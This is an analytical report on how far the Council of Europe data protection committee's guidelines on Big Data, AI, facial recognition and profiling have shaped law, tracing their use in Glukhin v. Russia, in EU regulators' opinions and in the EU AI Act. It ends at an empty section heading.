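# How far the Council of Europe's data protection guidelines on AI have shaped law, and where they fall short

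## The committee, its texts on AI and their legal status

The Consultative Committee of Convention 108, usually called the T-PD, brings together the states that have joined the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty. Between 2017 and 2021 it issued guidelines on Big Data, artificial intelligence and facial recognition, and prepared a recommendation on profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. All four texts are soft law, meaning official guidance that nobody has a legal duty to follow. Lawyers and officials disagree about how far the texts have changed national and European Union law, and about how well they protect people when AI harms a group or a society rather than one identifiable person.

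### The Council of Europe and its data protection treaty

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, is an organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. All 27 members of the European Union belong to it, but it is not an EU body and is separate from the European Council. Its two organs under its founding Statute are the Committee of Ministers, made up of government representatives, and an assembly.

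The Council of Europe drafts treaties, which bind only the states that join them, and its Committee of Ministers can address recommendations to governments. Unlike the EU, it cannot pass regulations that apply in every member state without a vote in any national parliament. Its best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, has its own court, the European Court of Human Rights, but its data protection treaty does not.

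That treaty is the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981), known as Convention 108 after its number in the treaty series. It has been in force since 1 October 1985. Article 4 obliges each party to write basic principles into its domestic law. Organisations must obtain personal data fairly and lawfully, store them for specified and legitimate purposes, keep them accurate and not hold them in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. Data on racial origin, political opinions, religion, health, sexual life and criminal convictions need extra safeguards. Individuals must be able to find out whether someone holds data on them, to see those data and to have unlawfully processed data corrected or erased. The drafters left the word "European" out of the title so that states on other continents could join, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory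 Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981). Uruguay is among those that have joined.

A protocol that opened for signature in October 2018 modernises the treaty. The amended version, the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018), adds rights directly relevant to AI. People have a right to have their views considered before a purely automated decision significantly affects them, and they may ask for the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them. Organisations must examine the likely impact of their processing before they begin. The list of sensitive data now includes biometric data that uniquely identify a person. Convention 108+ binds only the states that ratify it, and it had not entered into force by November 2021, when the last of the four texts appeared.

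EU countries also have the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, which binds companies and most public bodies directly and carries heavy fines. The two reforms ran in parallel, and according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Protocol amending the Convention* (2018), the drafters took great care to keep them consistent. The report also describes EU law as giving substance to the principles of Convention 108. The GDPR's rules on sending data abroad take into account whether a country has joined Convention 108, which gives states outside the EU a practical reason to join. This overlap makes the effect of a T-PD guideline hard to trace inside the EU. The GDPR usually already has a binding rule on the same subject, so a decision that agrees with both may not have been influenced by the guideline.

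### Who sits on the committee and how it decides

Each party to Convention 108 appoints a representative and a deputy to the T-PD. The treaty does not specify whom a government sends, so it may be a ministry official or someone from the data protection authority, the independent public body that supervises data protection law in a country. The Council of Europe's *Brazil and the Data protection Commission of Gabon to join the Committee* describes a forum that then had 53 parties, or nearly 70 participating countries including observers, and met in plenary twice a year in Strasbourg. The Council of Europe's *Observers* (2018) lists among the observers the EU, the United States, Japan, Interpol, the International Chamber of Commerce and two campaigning organisations, Privacy International and European Digital Rights. Governments outside the treaty, business and civil society can therefore follow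 the drafting, but only the parties can vote.

A Bureau runs the committee's work between plenaries. *Memorandum by the Secretariat on elections* (Council of Europe, 2024) lists a German chair, a Swiss vice-chair and members from Finland, Spain, Croatia, Italy and Uruguay, with one seat vacant. *T-PD's Rules of Procedure* (Council of Europe, 2014) sets out how the committee usually prepares and adopts a text; the committee issued a later version in June 2017. The Bureau appoints experts and prepares the draft, and members have four weeks to comment. The plenary then normally reads the draft twice, and at the second reading it debates only amendments that members submitted in writing at least a month earlier. Adoption requires a majority of the votes cast, with a majority of representatives present. The committee can also vote by correspondence, and a member who does not answer in time counts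 as abstaining. In matters within the EU's competence, the rules allow for a unanimous vote instead if a majority of the representatives present asks for one and a majority of the non-EU states agrees.

A guideline can thus pass even if some of the states it applies to oppose it, whereas a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Neither Convention 108 nor the 2014 rules mentions guidelines by that name. They fit best under Article 19(a) of the Convention, which allows the committee to make proposals for "facilitating or improving the application of the Convention".

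### The four texts

On 23 January 2017, the T-PD adopted the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the protection of individuals* (the Big Data guidelines) over the objections of Germany and Ireland. Alessandro Mantelero, a professor at the Politecnico di Torino, wrote the drafts. The guidelines address rule-makers and the organisations that process data. They adapt the principles of Convention 108 to the analysis of very large data sets, where asking for consent and limiting data to fixed purposes work poorly. They centre on the impact assessment, a documented study of the harm a system may do and how to reduce it.

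The guidelines on artificial intelligence and data protection followed on 25 January 2019, according to the Council of Europe's *Guidelines* page. Mantelero had prepared the committee's report on the subject. The Council of Europe's *New Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* describes the guidelines as advice to policy makers, AI developers, manufacturers and service providers on how to keep AI applications from undermining the right to data protection.

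The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on facial recognition* appeared on 28 January 2021 and build on a 2019 report by Sandra Azria and Frédéric Wickert. They have separate chapters for legislators and decision makers, for developers and suppliers, and for the public and private bodies that use the technology. They cover the legal basis, accuracy and security of such systems, and the committee proposed bans or strict limits for some uses.

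The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2021)8* on profiling dates from 3 November 2021 and replaces one from 2010. It addresses the governments of the member states and sets out when an organisation may profile people, what it must tell them and which kinds of profiling carry high risk. Its definition of profiling expressly includes machine learning. The T-PD did the preparatory work, including *Profiling and Convention 108+* (2019), a report on what had changed since 2010.

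The profiling text ranks above the guidelines because it was adopted by the Committee of Ministers rather than the T-PD. Under the T-PD's rules, it drafts recommendations and the Committee of Ministers adopts them, using a power in Article 15 of the Statute. A recommendation therefore expresses a common policy of the member governments, while a guideline expresses the view of a specialist committee. The Council of Europe's *Information on Committee of Ministers' adopted texts* states that recommendations are not binding, but that the Committee of Ministers may ask governments what they have done about them. No matching provision exists for the guidelines. When the recommendation came out, the Council of Europe's *Data protection* (2021) announcement called on states to make "privacy by design", or building safeguards into a system from the planning stage, legally binding, which the recommendation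 could not do itself.

The recommendation is also narrower because it is addressed only to member states of the Council of Europe. This excludes Uruguay, which is a party to Convention 108 but not a member. The Big Data guidelines are addressed to all parties to the convention, and to companies.

### From treaty to national law

The rule on purposes shows how the treaty, national statutes and the committee's guidelines relate. Article 5 of Convention 108 forbids the use of stored data in a way incompatible with the purposes for which an organisation stored them, but it does not define "incompatible". The committee's Big Data guidelines say that organisations should not process data further in ways that people might find unexpected or objectionable, which could include exposing people to greater risks than the original purpose involved. The treaty binds states, whose statutes repeat or refine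 its rule, and an authority or a court applies the statute to a bank or a shop. The guidelines may help a legislator draft the statute or a judge interpret it, but they create no obligations of their own.

A guideline has modest standing even as an aid to interpretation. The Committee of Ministers endorsed the 2018 explanatory report, so under the general law of treaties that report forms part of the context for interpreting Convention 108+. The Big Data guidelines have no such endorsement. A state also cannot meet its treaty duties just by circulating guidelines. The 2018 report defines the "law of the Parties" as enforceable rules, and notes that voluntary measures such as codes of practice may reinforce those rules but are not enough alone.

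The facial recognition guidelines had a further weakness when they appeared in January 2021, because they relied on Convention 108+, which was not in force. The committee wrote that parties to the treaty "shall ensure" respect for privacy and data protection, and it relied on Article 6, which expressly protects biometric data. The committee was therefore describing a future duty, except where the GDPR or a national law already imposed a similar one.

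When a state ignores a guideline, the other parties cannot take it to court, because Convention 108 contains no procedure for disputes between states. The treaty also gives the T-PD no power to impose sanctions, though a party may ask the committee for an opinion on how the treaty applies. Convention 108+ provides for a successor body, the Convention Committee, that would review how each party implements the treaty and recommend measures to those that fall short. Such a decision needs a four-fifths majority, and the state under review has no vote. *Council of Europe convention 108+* (2021), a law journal article, presents this review as strengthening the treaty. However, the review would assess compliance with the treaty rather than the guidelines, and its outcome would still be a recommendation.

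A company is not a party to Convention 108, and no authority can fine it just for departing from a guideline. An authority can fine it for breaking the national statute, because Article 10 of the convention commits each party to have sanctions and remedies. The guideline may then appear in the reasoning about what the statute required. Following the guidelines may also help a company that faces a penalty, because in the Big Data text the committee recommended that authorities take the company's efforts to reduce risk into account. But complying with a guideline is no defence if the company has broken a stricter statute.

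Citizens cannot sue over the guideline either. A woman who believes that a lender has profiled her unfairly can demand her data under national law, complain to the data protection authority, and go to court, where she can cite the guideline in support of her case. Whether she can invoke Convention 108 before a judge depends on how her country incorporates treaties. If she lives in a Council of Europe state and the national courts fail her, she can apply to the European Court of Human Rights, but she must argue a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. She can make that argument because the Court, in *M.S. v. Sweden* (1997), treated the protection of personal data as fundamental to the right to private and family life.

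### Uptake and influence

Non-binding texts can still change the law, and the Council of Europe's work on data protection began with two of them. The Committee of Ministers adopted resolutions on data banks in the private sector in 1973 and in the public sector in 1974. The 1981 explanatory report to Convention 108 records that the treaty's drafters started from the resolutions' principles. It also lists seven member states that had general data protection laws within five years of the 1974 resolution, and describes those laws as conforming to the same principles. The evidence that the resolutions influenced these national laws is weaker, because it rests only on similar content and timing. Sweden, one of the seven, passed its Data Act in May 1973, some months before the first resolution.

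This report distinguishes uptake from influence. Uptake is the visible use of a text by a court, an authority or a legislator, such as a citation or borrowed wording. Influence is a change in a rule or decision that would not have happened, or not in that form, without the text. A search of published documents can establish uptake, but establishing influence requires some knowledge of what the decision-maker would otherwise have done, which usually comes from drafts, minutes or the testimony of people who were present.

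In a hypothetical case, a supermarket chain sells its loyalty-card records to a life insurer, which uses them to set premiums. The data protection authority fines the chain under a statute that forbids incompatible uses of data, and cites the Big Data guidelines on unexpected processing in its decision. The citation counts as uptake of the guidelines, whether or not they influenced the outcome. If the authority had already fined another retailer for the same practice in 2015, before the guidelines existed, it would very probably have fined this one without them, so they had little or no influence. The guidelines did have influence if officials had accepted the sale in an earlier draft because shoppers had signed general terms, then reversed that view because a lawyer's memo quoting the guidelines persuaded them. This would be true even if an editor had cut the citation before the authority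 published its decision.

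## Checking whether non-binding guidelines change what states, regulators and courts do

A police force or company faces no penalty for disregarding a T-PD guideline. The obvious criticism is that organisations can ignore a guideline whenever compliance is costly, so only those that would have behaved well anyway follow it. The committee's AI texts are open to this criticism because they recommend expensive measures, such as repeated impact assessments, to organisations that often gain from the processing.

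De Hert and Papakonstantinou (2020), two legal scholars at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, give the main reply in *Framing Big Data in the Council of Europe and the EU data*. They argue that formal guidance from an official body acquires an "indirect binding effect" because the people it addresses know that courts and data protection authorities will take it into account when enforcing the law. On this account, a bank's lawyer reads the guideline because the authority that can fine the bank under a statute may use it to judge the bank's conduct. They add that guidance is quick to write and easy to update, and that it can deal with a single type of processing. They think a special statute on Big Data is neither advisable nor attainable, because the subject cuts across several fields of law and the term will soon fade.

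The reply depends on three claims: courts and authorities consult the guidance, organisations expect them to, and that expectation changes what organisations do. De Hert and Papakonstantinou cite no court decision or survey of companies to support this mechanism. They also apply it equally to guidance from national authorities, EU bodies, the Council of Europe and private standards organisations. A company in France has more reason to follow guidance from the French authority than from the T-PD, because the T-PD cannot fine it. The argument could therefore hold for official guidance in general even if the T-PD's texts have little influence.

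One of the two scholars had presented the comparison at a Council of Europe conference in November 2019, just before a T-PD plenary. This is a looser tie than that of Alessandro Mantelero, who drafted the Big Data guidelines for the committee, but it is relevant to weighing their praise for the Council's "timely, comprehensive and balanced approach".

Both positions can be tested against a decision in four steps. The first is to find a citation of the guideline. The second is to check how the citation is used, since a court may list a text among its background materials and never return to it. The third is to look for a rule that differs from the earlier one, and the fourth is to ask what would have happened without the guideline.

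### Glukhin v. Russia

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prosecution over peaceful protests. The police found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel, identified him in less than two days and arrested him at an underground station on 30 August. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

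In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found violations of Glukhin's right to private life and his freedom of expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages. The police had left no record of using facial recognition, and Russian law did not require one. The Court still accepted that they had used it to identify him from images on Telegram and to locate him through live cameras, because nothing else explained how quickly they had identified him and the government did not deny it.

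In paragraph 37 of the judgment, the Court reproduces long extracts from the T-PD's facial recognition guidelines under the heading "Relevant international material". The same part of the judgment includes four other official texts: a 2020 report by the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, a 1987 Committee of Ministers recommendation on police data, the EU's 2016 directive on police data, and guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. It also includes a report by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project, on the use of cameras against protesters.

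The Court relies on the OVD-Info report as evidence of what Russian police do, but of the five official texts it refers back only to the T-PD guidelines. It does so in paragraph 86, when weighing how seriously the police had interfered with Glukhin's private life. It calls the measures "particularly intrusive", especially the live facial recognition, and in support cites only its earlier reference to the guidelines in paragraph 37. It therefore concludes that the police needed a high level of justification, and the highest level for live facial recognition. Prosecuting a peaceful man for a minor offence could not meet that standard. The guidelines thus support a premise of the decision, but only through one cross-reference in brackets, without discussion.

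The Court's demand for legal safeguards comes from its own earlier judgments, above all *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), on the retention of fingerprints and DNA. It holds that a state using facial recognition must have detailed rules on its scope and strong protection against abuse. This resembles the committee's advice to legislators, but the details differ. The Court lists authorisation procedures, supervision and remedies among the things missing from Russian law. Its list does not include a minimum accuracy for the algorithm or a system open to audit, both of which the committee had asked legislators to require.

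The T-PD rejects the idea that biometric processing of online images is lawful just because people made the images public themselves. The Court quotes this passage but does not rule on the disputed point, even though it bore directly on the Telegram photographs and Russian law allowed the processing of some data that people had made public. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, count this omission among the judgment's main failings, because police forces and companies that collect faces from social media rely on the argument the T-PD rejects.

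The judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* set out a new graded standard of justification for facial recognition, with the highest level required for live use. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez describe it as the first judgment on the compatibility of facial recognition with human rights, though the Court had already held in *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020) that police interfere with private life when they store photographs to which they could apply the technology. The Court did not impose a ban, and it expressly declined to decide whether facial recognition can be justified in general. Cocito (2024) considers that the ruling added nothing of substance to the position the EU institutions had reached in December 2023, and that it gives campaigners no precedent for a general prohibition. Any effect in Russia is also doubtful, because the country ceased to be a party to the European Convention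 on Human Rights in September 2022 and its government had stopped communicating with the Court about the case six months earlier.

Glukhin would very probably have won without the guidelines. The Court had already found that his conviction violated his freedom of expression, its case law already treated data about participation in peaceful protest as sensitive, and the government offered little defence. The UN report in the same file also describes facial recognition as intrusive, so the judges had another source to cite. The guidelines could more plausibly have influenced the graded standard. The judges may have adopted it because of the committee's text, or they may have already held that view and wanted a reference for it. The published judgment does not show which, and the judges deliberated in private.

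The case therefore supports what de Hert and Papakonstantinou argue about courts, because a court took a T-PD guideline into account even though the guideline rested on Convention 108+, which was not in force. The Court and the committee belong to the same organisation, so a citation by a national court or regulator would be stronger evidence. The case is not evidence of whether police forces follow the guidelines, because the Moscow police acted some seventeen months before the committee adopted them. At most, it gives police lawyers elsewhere in Europe a reason to read the guidelines now.

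### Regulators and national laws

The EDPB's Guidelines 05/2022, on facial recognition in law enforcement, are a natural place to look for signs that regulators have taken up the T-PD's guidelines. The extracts quoted in the Glukhin judgment are similar to the T-PD's text. Both bodies want a specific legal basis for each use and a test of strict necessity, and both object to police use of faces taken from the internet. In those extracts, though, the EDPB bases its case on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the case law of the EU's Court of Justice and the 2016 police directive. That directive already allowed the police to process biometric data for identification only where "strictly necessary", almost five years before the T-PD adopted its guidelines, so the EDPB did not need the T-PD to arrive at that test.

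The Court reproduced the EDPB's text without its footnotes, which could cite the T-PD. The full text has not been checked for citations, nor has the Italian data protection authority's 2021 opinion on SARI Real Time, a live facial recognition system for the police. Until they are checked, neither document is evidence for or against the guidelines' influence.

Citations alone would not show how guidelines and national practice influence each other, because some of the officials who negotiate the guidelines also work for the national bodies that may apply them. The list of participants in the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026) on the T-PD's June plenary includes staff of the data protection authorities of Germany, Italy, Hungary and Poland, and ministry officials from Estonia, Finland and Norway. An official who has spent two years negotiating a guideline may apply it at home without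 citing it. The same official may also have had the home authority's existing policy written into the guideline. Similar wording in a guideline and a later national decision could therefore reflect influence in either direction, and only drafts or testimony could distinguish the two.

National statutes and bills, inside and outside the EU, have also not been checked for citations of the four texts or borrowing from them. Argentina would be a good place to start, because its data protection authority chaired the T-PD in June 2026 and briefed the plenary on a new Argentine data protection bill. If the bill's drafters used the guidelines, the explanatory documents might show it.

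The Council of Europe's model contractual clauses, which are also non-binding, have had a more clearly documented effect outside the EU. They are standard terms that organisations can put in a contract when they send personal data abroad. According to the same report, Uruguay's authority has approved them for all organisations in the country that control personal data, making Uruguay the second party to do so. The four steps give a firm result here: the authority's decision names the clauses, its whole purpose is to approve them, it gives organisations a legal route for transfers, and it could not have been made without the clauses. The committee also tracks recognition of the clauses through a questionnaire to the parties. The AI guidelines need no such approval, so a state can follow or ignore them without producing any document.

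### Signs of weak commitment

Germany and Ireland objected to the Big Data guidelines in the January 2017 vote, and three other states abstained. *Guidelines on Protecting Individuals' Personal Data in a World of Big Data* (2017), a short notice on a law journal's website, lists the abstaining states as Denmark, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg, out of 50 voting members. It gives no reasons for the objections. The committee's own meeting report would be a better source for these figures, but it has not been checked.

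Only five of the 50 states dissented, but Ireland's position matters more than its size suggests because several of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Germany also objected but stayed involved in the committee's work, and a German later chaired it. The lack of dissent from the other 45 states is not strong evidence that they are committed to the guidelines. A government gives up very little by voting for a text that creates no obligations, and has no particular reason to oppose it even if it intends to ignore it.

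Ratifying a treaty requires more of a state, so it is a better measure. Convention 108+ needs 38 ratifications to enter into force. Greece and Monaco supplied the 32nd and 33rd in March 2025 (Council of Europe, *Greece becomes the 32nd and Monaco the 33rd state to ratify Convention*), and Moldova followed fourteen months later, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+*, 2026). At the June plenary, the convention had 46 signatures and 34 ratifications, which left it four ratifications short, with twelve states having signed but not ratified. The monthly lists in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) show no further ratifications in September, October or the November entries, which run to the 9th.

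Ratification has been slow in the eight years since the protocol opened for signature. States that have not ratified may have reasons other than disagreement with the committee's advice on AI. A state must bring its domestic law into line with Convention 108+ before it ratifies, which can take a parliament years. EU members also have less to gain, because the GDPR already gives their residents similar rights. At the June meeting, Monaco's ambassador, who chairs the Committee of Ministers' legal rapporteurs' group, reported that member states increasingly expected the treaty to enter into force soon.

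A text can also be weak because of what its drafters allow. In 2010 the campaigning network European Digital Rights (EDRi) made this objection in its *ENDitorial* to a draft of the first recommendation on profiling. Earlier drafts were aimed at the private sector and let governments choose whether to extend the rules to public bodies, but the June 2010 draft appeared to assume that public authorities would profile people. EDRi read it as allowing states, when "necessary", to use profiling and to avoid much of the recommendation, including the parts on lawfulness, information and individual rights.

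The objection identifies a problem that sanctions would not fix. If a recommendation lets a government exempt its own police, the government can comply fully without changing anything, and a study that counted compliant states would overstate the recommendation's effect. But the objection concerns that draft, and it does not show that the text adopted later in 2010 had the same defect, still less the 2021 recommendation that replaced it.

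### Two routes to binding obligations

One way to check is to use the reviews that Convention 108+ would introduce for each party. The Council of Europe's *Information Elements on the Evaluation and Follow-up Mechanism* (2019) describes the process. A working group of six members and a president would send the state a questionnaire about its legislation, its case law and the independence of its data protection authority. The group could also visit the country and take evidence from campaigning organisations. Members from the state under review would not take part. The group would then draft a report for the full committee to approve.

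The committee would review each state at least every six years, and could do so sooner after a court judgment or a serious incident. It could also examine a single theme in all parties at once, such as the safeguards for sensitive data. A review of that kind could cover police use of facial recognition. It would also collect statutes and decisions that researchers now have to find country by country, which would make the influence of the guidelines easier to study.

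None of this can begin as a treaty procedure until the 38th ratification. Even then, the review could end only in a recommendation. A government that resisted would not be fined, but it would face embarrassment in front of other governments and possibly questions about whether data can safely flow to its territory.

The other route is a separate, binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) counts 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Canada, Japan and Uruguay. The EU ratified first, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on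 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's treaty list for that month.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month waiting period, before it enters into force. It has two so far, one of them from the EU, which is not a member state, so it still needs three more, including at least two from member states.

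The Framework Convention covers public authorities and private bodies acting for them. For other companies, each party must address the risks but has some choice about how. These choices already differ, as shown by the declarations collected in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database on overheid.nl. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors directly. The EU will do so through its AI Act, so companies there gain few new duties. Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

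The new treaty would not make the T-PD's guidelines binding, but judges and regulators could also use them to work out what a general duty to protect privacy requires of a particular AI system. As under Convention 108, they could choose not to consult the guidelines.

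## Testing the claim of influence on the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, a directly binding regulation, bans several practices that the T-PD had asked legislators to restrict, which could suggest that the guidelines influenced the Act. The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, the European Parliament and the member governments amended it, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It also lists "high-risk" uses, which are lawful if the organisations involved meet conditions such as testing and human oversight, and imposes some duties to tell people when they are exposed to certain kinds of AI.

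Similar concerns in the guidelines and the AI Act are weak evidence of influence, since many lawyers and campaigners had the same worries about facial recognition in 2021. An unusual phrase or exception that appears in both would be stronger evidence. The case for influence also depends on which text came first, whether officials credited a source in the drafting papers, and whether any other body was making the same demand.

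### The facial recognition limits and Article 5

| Use | T-PD guidelines, January 2021 | Article 5 of the Act | The Act compared with the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affect recognition | Prohibit linking it to, for instance, hiring, insurance or education. No exceptions listed. | Bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. | Weaker on insurance, but wider than faces |
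| Sorting people by sensitive traits | Prohibit facial recognition for the sole purpose of determining skin colour, beliefs, sex, racial or ethnic origin, age, health or social condition, unless the law has safeguards against discrimination. | Bans using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired data sets and for some police work. | Mixed: different traits, and no general exception for safeguards |
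| Live police use in public places | Hold a democratic debate and consider a moratorium. Allow only strictly necessary and proportionate use. | Bans it, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent grave threats, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. | Stricter |
| Private use in places such as shopping centres | Prohibit it, except for private bodies with tasks like those of public authorities. | No ban. | Silent |

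The T-PD wanted to stop organisations from using affect recognition in decisions such as those about jobs, insurance or schooling, but it did not ask for a complete ban. The Act treats an insurer's system for reading emotions in customers' faces as high-risk but does not forbid it. Its definition of emotion recognition covers emotions and intentions but omits the personality traits that the T-PD mentioned. The definition also includes voice and other biometric data, whereas the T-PD dealt only with faces.

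The T-PD's guidelines include a broad exception for sorting people by sensitive traits. A state can permit the practice by passing a law with suitable safeguards, and the guidelines give medical research as an example. *Facial recognition*, the Council of Europe's press release announcing the guidelines, omits this exception. Anyone who compares the Act with the press release alone will think the guidelines are stricter than they are.

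The wording of the Act's list suggests a different origin. "Religious or philosophical beliefs" and "sex life or sexual orientation" appear in the GDPR's 2016 list of sensitive data. The ban omits skin colour, age and social condition, which distinguish the T-PD's list.

The T-PD left each state to choose between banning live facial recognition by police and strictly limiting it. Under its guidelines, a state that allows it should make the police justify the place and time of each deployment and set criteria for watch lists. The police should also automatically delete the face templates of passers-by who match nobody. The Act bans this use with exceptions, which police can use only if their country has passed a law allowing it and a judge or independent authority has approved the use. In an emergency, they can start before getting approval if they apply for it within 24 hours.

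The police rules in the two texts contain one similar phrase. The T-PD would allow covert live use only, if at all, to prevent "an imminent and substantial risk to public safety". The Commission's 2021 proposal made an exception for a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to life or physical safety, and the final Act keeps those words. The similarity suggests influence, but phrases of this kind are common in police law, and the T-PD applied its version only to covert use. The Commission's White Paper on AI announced a European debate on remote biometric identification in February 2020, eleven months before the T-PD called for a democratic debate.

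The guidelines and the Act differ most on private companies. Under the guidelines, a company needs a person's explicit consent, and walking through a shopping centre does not count as consent. The company may use facial recognition only where the person takes part, for example at a door, and must offer an easy alternative such as a badge or password. The Act's ban on live identification covers only law enforcement, so a shop that scans customers for known shoplifters does not breach Article 5, though the GDPR still restricts such processing. Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban anyone from using live identification in public places, but after negotiations with the member governments, the final Act left out the ban on private use.

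### How the ban on emotion recognition came about

The T-PD published its guidelines on 28 January 2021. The EU has observer status on the committee, so its officials could have known the text before then. Yet the Commission's proposal, published twelve weeks later, contained no ban on emotion recognition; the ban entered the Act later. The proposal required organisations to inform people exposed to such systems, and it classed police and migration authorities' use of them as high-risk. The omission does not prove that officials rejected the T-PD's advice, because a proposal of that size was probably close to finished by January.

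In *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, issued on 18 June 2021, the EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and asked for a ban in every sector, with exceptions for well-specified health or research uses. The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The opinion does not mention the T-PD, though it cites a 2020 report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights on a different point.

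In *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines*, the campaign network EDRi also called for bans on emotion recognition and on sorting people by gender, sexuality or ethnicity. It presented the joint opinion as endorsing its argument that data protection law needed additional rules.

In June 2023 Parliament voted for a ban on emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education. The final text keeps the ban for workplaces and education but adds an exception for medical or safety reasons. It classifies emotion recognition by police and border authorities as high-risk instead of banning it.

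The final wording is closer to the joint opinion than to the guidelines. Article 5 forbids AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in the two settings. The EDPB and EDPS had used the same words, while the T-PD wrote of "affect recognition" and "inner feelings". Even this match does not prove borrowing, because the Commission's proposal already defined emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions, and both later texts could have taken the verb from there. The medical exception also has a counterpart in the joint opinion but not in the guidelines.

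The choice of settings is the only remaining evidence for the T-PD's influence. The data protection bodies wanted a general ban, whereas the T-PD singled out hiring and education, and the final ban covers work and education. But the legislators had their own reason for choosing these settings. Recital 44 in the Act's preamble explains the ban by referring to the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and students, and to doubts about the science.

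### Shared advisers and the drafting record

Some of the people who wanted limits on facial recognition were in contact with both the Council of Europe and the EU. EDRi is an observer at the T-PD and campaigned on the Act. In *Council of Europe proposes ban on certain facial recognition applications*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, welcomed the guidelines and said it had been advising the Council of Europe on limiting and banning certain kinds of biometric recognition. Its three founders had also sat on the EU's expert group on AI. If the same advisers made the same case in Strasbourg and Brussels, the two texts would resemble each other even if no EU legislator had read the guidelines.

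ALLAI's objections also show where the Act differs from the guidelines. ALLAI wanted the Council of Europe to cover voice, gait and heart rate as well as faces, and argued that no sound science supports reading inner emotions from any of them. The Act's ban extends beyond faces, and recital 44 expresses doubts about the science. The T-PD had written only that the technology can "arguably" detect such things. ALLAI had advised on the guidelines, so it is not a neutral judge of them, but its criticism of their scope gives its praise some credibility.

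The Center for AI and Digital Policy, then part of the Dukakis Institute, reported the guidelines in its newsletter in almost the same words as the press release. It left out the safeguards exception and did not assess the guidelines. It noted that its 2020 report had found many European campaign groups already pushing for a ban on facial surveillance. The T-PD's guidelines therefore reached people who worked on AI policy, but those people already knew about calls for a ban.

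Documents from the drafting could settle some of this. The Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal. Parliament produced committee reports, hundreds of amendments (some with written justifications) and a separate report on AI in criminal law. Whether any of these, or the Act's other recitals, cites the T-PD has not been checked. A citation in the impact assessment would establish uptake, but it would be weak evidence of influence on the emotion recognition ban, which the Commission did not propose. A citation in the justification for Parliament's amendment on the ban would be much stronger evidence.

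Until someone finds such a citation, the case for the T-PD's influence on this ban is that it spoke first and that the settings partly overlap. The joint opinion is a more likely influence because it came from bodies whose job includes advising on EU legislation, addressed the proposal directly, and is closer in wording to the final text.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and for how long they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then notify the supervising authority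 of the results.

Impact assessments are central to the T-PD's guidelines, so Article 27 of the AI Act, which requires them, seems a likely place to find their influence. In its facial recognition guidelines, the T-PD asked organisations to consult the people affected, publish the result and repeat the assessment at regular intervals. Article 27 is weaker on all three points. It requires an update only when circumstances change, and it does not require consultation or publication of the full assessment.

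Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the duty to conduct these assessments to two older practices, human rights impact assessments and data protection impact assessments. The European Parliament added the duty to the Commission's draft, and the legislators later narrowed it. Mantelero cites the T-PD, the Council of Europe's data protection committee, once, in a footnote, and does not name its guidelines as a source of the duty.

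That omission is informative because Mantelero drafted the Big Data guidelines and analysed their risk assessment procedure in *Regulating Big Data* (2017). Few people knew more about a possible link or had more reason to point it out. If the guidelines had been an obvious source for Article 27, Mantelero would probably have included them. However, Mantelero may have been reluctant to claim credit, and a history of impact assessments need not cover everything that Parliament's negotiators read.

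The dates also make other sources more likely. The EU adopted the GDPR, with its own data protection impact assessment, in April 2016, nine months before the T-PD adopted the Big Data guidelines. In 2020 the Agency for Fundamental Rights called on public and private organisations to assess how AI could harm fundamental rights, and the EDPB and EDPS quoted that advice in 2021. The EDPB and EDPS also argued that both the provider and the user of a system should carry out an assessment, because a provider cannot foresee every use. The duty to carry out an assessment under Article 27 falls on users.

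### EU influence on Convention 108+

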